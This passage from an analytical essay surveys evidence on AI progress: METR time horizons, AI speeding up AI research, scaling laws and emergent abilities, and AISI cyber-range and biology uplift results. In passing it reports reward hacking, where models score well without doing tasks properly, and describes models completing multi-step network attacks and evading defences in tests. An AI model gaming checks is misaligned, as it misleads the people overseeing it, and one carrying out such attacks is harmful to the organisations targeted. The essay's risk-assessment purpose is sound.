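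The difference between the 50% and 80% horizons matters to anyone who wants to use these systems, since a company would not let an agent run its accounts if half its attempts failed. METR says the two trends are very similar, so the 80% horizon lags behind but grows at about the same pace. A 50% success rate is also enough for some threat models, because an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed may need only one success.

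Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. When METR moved the same tasks from its old harness to a new one, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in task scores was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3. These changes are small compared with a 200-fold increase, but they are big enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

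Flawed tasks are another source of error. In the January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and altered 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. Together with the new tasks and the new harness, these changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR also searches for runs in which a model scored well without doing the task properly, a form of reward hacking. People review these runs before METR publishes a result, so a horizon depends partly on human judgements about what counts as cheating.

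The most serious objection is that real work is messier than these tests. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite right answer. The human completion times it uses are for someone new to the project, who may be much slower than a colleague who already knows it. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check.

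Naam argues from AI companies' internal figures that the difference is enormous. He calculates that on real research tasks, AI systems have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting in AI's favour for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's trend implied.

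OpenAI's own figures look better for longer tasks. *Research acceleration* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length they could manage at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. The 80% horizon could still barely move if short tasks often fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request. OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

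Naam has a good case that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how much work a company can hand over today. His case that real capabilities are rising slowly is weaker, because it depends heavily on the choice of an 80% threshold and on a few months of data.

Outside software, the evidence is thinner still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels and often from less reliable data. In November 2026, METR published its newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports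 that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Yet models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. METR did rate the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Progress could accelerate again if AI took over more of the research that produces AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. I. J. Good, who called the result an "intelligence explosion", argued in 1965 that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people need to make.

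Whether AI-assisted research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and that each generation doubles the speed of research. If later generations are no harder to build, they take six months, then three, then one and a half, and the total never exceeds two years. If each generation is twice as hard to build as the last, every one still takes 12 months.

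AI companies use AI heavily in their own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day its people worked. By October, according to ixbt, the figure was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, counting eight hours of continuous running as one workday. The median researcher's agents would have cost about $2,400 a day at list prices.

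These numbers describe how much AI the researchers use. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that OpenAI's measures of research activity don't by themselves show that science is progressing faster. The agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models.

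Staff opinion is similarly hard to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are poor at estimating such effects.

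Even if the twelvefold gain for individuals is accurate, the company as a whole may speed up by much less. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, because an experiment still has to run or a person still has to decide what to try, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times faster.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*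 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined scores for unreleased models, data on computing and training, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment's main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

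The main public evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

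Outsiders can't fully check any of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

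There are also rival explanations. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. METR's result rules out only one such input, the growth of training computation, and a company can also run more experiments and hire more researchers.

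OpenAI's figures give some support to the sceptics. Progress of 16.4 index points a year is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14, far from double. The comparison is crude because the two rates cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index, but it is a reason not to assume that METR's finding about one company holds for the whole industry. By contrast, Mowshowitz writes that released models could suggest steady progress with one step up at Mythos, but that this account fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

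People who accept a twofold speed-up still disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman expects people to keep making the major advances. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) concedes that AI systems already improve some of the tools used to train them, including algorithms. But he compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but are still far from getting them to sustain one another. He argues that current systems optimise goals that people give them, and that nobody has explained how that process would invent a concept as new as calculus or evolution.

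Klainerman's argument is stronger against a fully autonomous loop than against acceleration in general. The speed-up METR describes comes mainly from AI assisting human researchers, which doesn't require AI to invent new paradigms. If he is right, though, the need for human insight will eventually limit how much that assistance can speed up research.

According to ixbt, OpenAI's researchers told the company that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had still come mostly from people, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another researcher believed he was still better than AI at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

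## What scaling predicts and what it does not

Developers spend heavily on larger training runs partly because they can estimate in advance how much better the resulting model will be. They make these estimates with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it. Scaling laws forecast a model's average error in predicting text very well, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do. The serious-harm premise depends on particular abilities, such as writing software that breaks into a server, so a low average error can't establish that premise.

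### How a scaling law works

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known scaling law. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and summarised the results in one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

- *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, meaning the average of the penalty −ln *p* that the training program calculates for each prediction. Lower is better.
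- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can always know how a text will continue.
- *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The constant *A* sets how large it is, and *α* sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
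- *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, with *B* and *β* playing the same roles.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. The original paper's margins of error were also so narrow that about 600,000 training runs would have been needed to justify them. The corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658.

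For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.1746, or 2.173. The table repeats the calculation for larger models. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so each of the first two steps down the table multiplies the computation by 100.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
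|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.173 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Large example | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.199, and the next lowers it by only 0.088. A loss of 2.173 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 11%. At a loss of 1.974, that probability is about 14%, and a perfect model would reach only about 16%.

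Hoffmann and colleagues also used their results to predict how to improve on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on comparatively little text. They calculated that a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, would do better for about the same computation. They then built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, even though it was more than four times as large as any model used to fit their formula. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had earlier used a scaling law to recommend putting most extra computation into larger models instead of more text. Their law also described real regularities, so a formula that fits past training runs well is not necessarily a good guide to planning the next one.

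OpenAI used a simpler law for GPT-4, *L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*, where *C* is training computation, *c* is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and *a* and *b* are constants chosen to fit the data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most about a ten-thousandth of the computation, then fitted the curve to their losses and extended it to GPT-4. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. The forecast was highly accurate when tested on the company's own code, which GPT-4 had not seen in training.

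### Why loss does not identify abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny share of it. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem. A model that raises the probability it gives those answers from 10% to nearly 100% has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0000023, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

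OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill directly. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only on problems that even the small models solve at least once in many attempts. If small models never show a skill, there is nothing to extrapolate from. OpenAI also reported that a trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

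### The dispute over emergent abilities

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but their abilities improve unevenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrated this with GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely better than guessing, while the full model scored 60%.

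Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues worried that dangerous abilities could appear in the same way, without showing up in tests on smaller models. They also thought the predictable gains from scaling made the problem worse by encouraging companies to invest in models whose specific abilities they could not predict, which Bowman later called buying a mystery box.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples, which included techniques as well as tasks. For instance, asking a model to write out its reasoning helped with mathematical word problems only once the model had roughly 100 billion parameters. They did not claim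 that each ability has a fixed threshold, since better training data can make it appear in a smaller model.

The main reply came in 2023. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and that a single mistake counts as failure. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

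| Accuracy per token | Success on the whole task | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

An improvement in per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 hardly shows in the success rate, but the further rise to 0.95 looks like a breakthrough. Counting wrong tokens instead shows steady progress. A small test makes the jump look more sudden, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

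The evidence fitted this account well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the jump became a gradual rise. Using more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain emergent abilities by choosing harsh scoring rules. They acknowledged that treating mistakes as independent is only an approximation, but it matched the published curves.

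### What the reply leaves standing

Choosing a better metric afterwards is not the same as making a forecast. To predict the success rates in the table, someone would have had to think of the task before the larger model was trained, know how many tokens it required and forecast the accuracy per token very precisely. A forecast of 0.90 that could be off by 0.03 in either direction gives an expected success rate anywhere from 25% to 48%, and the range is relatively wider for longer tasks. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models were assigning more probability to the correct answers as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this was still not enough to predict the size at which the scores would rise.

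People often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a user sees failure turn into success even if the underlying accuracy rose smoothly. For the same reason, a gradual fall in token errors does little to reassure someone worried about a model that can complete a whole attack.

Some jumps also remain after the change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models at successive points in training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that otherwise identical models that start from different random numbers can split into a group that acquires an ability and a group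 that doesn't, so a smooth average across many models may hide jumps in individual models. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), attributes some reported cases, but not all, to the choice of metric.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained, such as reasoning by analogy. The argument about metrics does not apply to this kind of surprise, because no scoring rule helps with an ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could make it discuss any subject with the right inputs.

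### Forecasting task performance since 2025

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often forecasts of particular tasks succeed. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance worsened as loss fell, improved and then declined, improved suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

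Small changes to the set-up also mattered. One test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, though the studies shared some training data. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring loss on a different body of text could change which training data looked better. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices in fitting the curve could change the conclusion, and that many papers omitted details needed to repeat the work.

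Multiple-choice tests show why a score can be harder to forecast than the ability behind it. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and no wrong option more than 25%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 40% but one wrong option 45%, so it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identified this as a main cause of the difficulty.

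Better methods can make these forecasts more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the usual formula with a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy scores and its loss on individual tokens. Its forecasts on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise cites work in which accuracy often followed simple laws when researchers kept the training conditions constant. These results suggest that much of the unreliability comes from current methods and may be fixable. But a method with a low average error can still be far off on one task, and large errors matter most for safety. The neural network also needs a series of earlier scores, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody is measuring.

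### Scaling after pretraining

A scaling law for pretraining says little about the gains that now come from reinforcement learning. Developers lacked an equivalent law for this stage until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour):

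*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after *C* units of computation, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the model approaches. *A* and *B* are not the constants in Hoffmann's formula. The model has made half of its possible gain at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, doubling the computation from that point brings the model to two-thirds of the possible gain, and a tenfold increase brings it to 91%.

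Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's for GPT-4, and the training and test problems came from the same collection of mathematics problems. The curve's ceiling also depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the network raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones. A forecast therefore holds only for the method it was based on, and developers keep changing their methods.

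In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared this S-shaped curve with a law in which every tenfold increase in computation improves performance by the same amount. Both fitted the results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were very reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in programming and planning. Only the S-shaped curve predicts a ceiling, and most training runs are too short to show which law is right.

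Longer forecasts have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) accurately predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times more computation, but it studied programs that play two computer games, not language models. The choice of metric mattered there too, since a rating based on comparisons between players, like those used in chess, was much easier to forecast than the average game score.

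Developers can also raise performance by letting a finished model reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has compared this with doing more reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models o1 and o3. He estimates that 100 times as much computation per answer commonly raises a score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. These are rough readings of charts from which OpenAI had removed some numbers, and he notes that some models stop improving before they reach 80%.

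### Whether scaling will keep delivering

Data could become a limit on scaling. By Hoffmann's formula, text and model size should grow at the same rate to make the best use of computation, so a model trained with 10,000 times Chinchilla's computation would need about 100 times as much text, or 140 trillion tokens. The supply of good human writing is finite, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues listed the need for more high-quality data as a challenge.

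Reinforcement learning partly gets around this. Khatri and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The models generated new attempts each time, so the researchers needed problems with checkable answers instead of fresh text. This approach works least well where answers are hard to check, as in much scientific and managerial work.

Ord bases his pessimism on cost and power. He expects reinforcement learning to grow more slowly once it takes up a large part of the computing budget, a prediction also made in the online essay on METR's January figures. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase makes the whole training run several times more expensive. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one between successive early GPT models would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.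 He calculates that such an increase, starting from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, would use about five years of the world's electricity production. Longer reasoning instead raises the company's cost for every answer.

In early 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and only a little in 2026. He thought that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that companies could afford roughly another tenfold after that. He expected scaling to matter less than before, perhaps half as much, but did not claim that overall progress would halve, and he acknowledged that a new method could revive scaling. He also expected that METR's time horizons might keep rising as companies spent more on each answer, so a rise alone would not refute him. The steady growth of the Epoch index up to autumn 2026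 doesn't refute him either, since he expected the main slowdown later.

One participant in the thread responded with OpenAI's argument that the value of AI systems is growing exponentially along with their cost. A model that can complete a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, in which case companies could keep paying the rising costs, but this would not increase the supply of electricity.

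Improvements in efficiency are a stronger reply, because Ord's million-fold figure is based on methods staying roughly the same. If chips and training algorithms kept improving at the rates Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave in 2024, effective computation would rise a hundredfold in less than four years with no increase in spending. Nobody knows whether those rates will last. Ord makes a good case that developers can't sustain progress just by using more computation, but his forecast of a slowdown also depends on them not finding enough better ways to use it.

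Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, however much computation they get. Most respondents to the AAAI survey likewise doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. One of LeCun's arguments is that errors compound, as in the arithmetic behind the dispute over metrics. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and cannot recover, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer is almost never correct.

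Models now complete software tasks that require many thousands of tokens, which this argument would rule out. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but a model that writes out its reasoning can correct its mistakes, and an agent can run its program and fix what fails.

LeCun's deeper argument is that text carries too little information about the physical world. A child learns how objects behave by watching and handling them, and LeCun thinks a machine will similarly need to learn an internal model of the world, largely from video and other sensory data, before it can plan well. The history of scaling gives some reason for caution about such claims. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. As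 Wei and colleagues recount, Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. But Word in Context is a narrow test of language, and success on it is weak evidence that more text and computation can teach a machine to plan in the physical world.

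## Whether scaled-up systems can do serious harm

Serious harm can mean anything from a crippled company to the end of humanity. The serious-harm premise may therefore be true of small disasters and unproven for large ones, so it helps to grade harm by its scale and by whether people could recover from it:

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one organisation | A company or agency loses control of its systems or data | Attackers take over a firm's network |
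| Mass casualties | One event kills or injures large numbers of people | Nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 |
| Harm on a civilisational scale | The damage reaches about a tenth of the world's population or more, but humanity can recover | The Black Death |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to shape its future | None so far |

The one-tenth mark comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, as does the example of the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people.

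*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, wanted to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, but the cult lacked the means to achieve its aim. Much of the worry about AI and weapons is that AI could give such groups the means.

### How developers set thresholds

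In their safety frameworks, AI developers describe in advance an ability that would make some serious harm feasible. They test new models for this dangerous capability and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has it, or once they can no longer rule it out. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework if it meets either of two conditions:

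- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in early August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. By the September launch, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold for them. It strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated its internal systems more strictly, monitored everything the model did, including its chain of thought, and introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

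The "cannot rule out" standard matters because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. One successful attack proves that the model has the ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it too little computation or poor tools.

Capability tests are designed to find the most a model can do, so testers often switch off its safeguards, give it network access and tell it to attack. A successful attack then shows what the model could do for a malicious user, but not how likely it is to attack unasked. To measure that, testers would have to give the model an ordinary job in which an attack was possible but not requested, and see how often it attacked.

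### Cyberattacks

The most direct evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. In its simpler cyber tests, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level versions of these tests, which no model could complete before April 2025.

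A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them. The Last Ones represents a company network and has 32 steps, from first scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system and has seven steps. The newest and hardest range is Zero Energy.

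| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
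| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for the later version of Mythos Preview. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and nine of the 20 succeeded, the split would be at least this uneven more than a third of the time. Even a real doubling of the success rate could come from a small gain on each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of them would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. The successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence, since no earlier model had completed that range.

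The main objection to the spring results was that nobody was defending the networks. The tests also did not penalise the models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI itself concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

Zero Energy partly answers this objection. AISI built it over five months with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the first try. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours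 and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The test still had important gaps. Zero Energy had automated protection but no person or AI responding to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons. The network was small and, unusually for a modern company, used no cloud services. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur also describes a set-up error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside.

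AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better software around the model or a human partner could improve its performance.

It is still unclear whether a model could evade a good security team, and tests by Irregular, an AI security company, give some reason to doubt it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at every individual challenge in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the two models' evasion scores were almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Irregular judged that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

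Many organisations have no such security team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design of Zero Energy, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. These results, together with AI agents' break-ins to several real systems during 2026, make it likely that these models could seriously damage a poorly defended organisation.

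### Biological weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could make biological attacks more likely. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and reason that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. If AI assistants gave the same skills to a hundred times as many people, the danger would grow a hundredfold. The argument depends on AI giving people practical skill as well as information, and on the newcomers being about as likely as the experts to misuse it.

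AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed people with doctorates or equivalent experience on its biology questions, where those people scored 38%. But it cautions that such knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners in an actual laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its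 genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

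The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 may have helped beginners somewhat, or not at all, but probably did not make them several times as likely to succeed.

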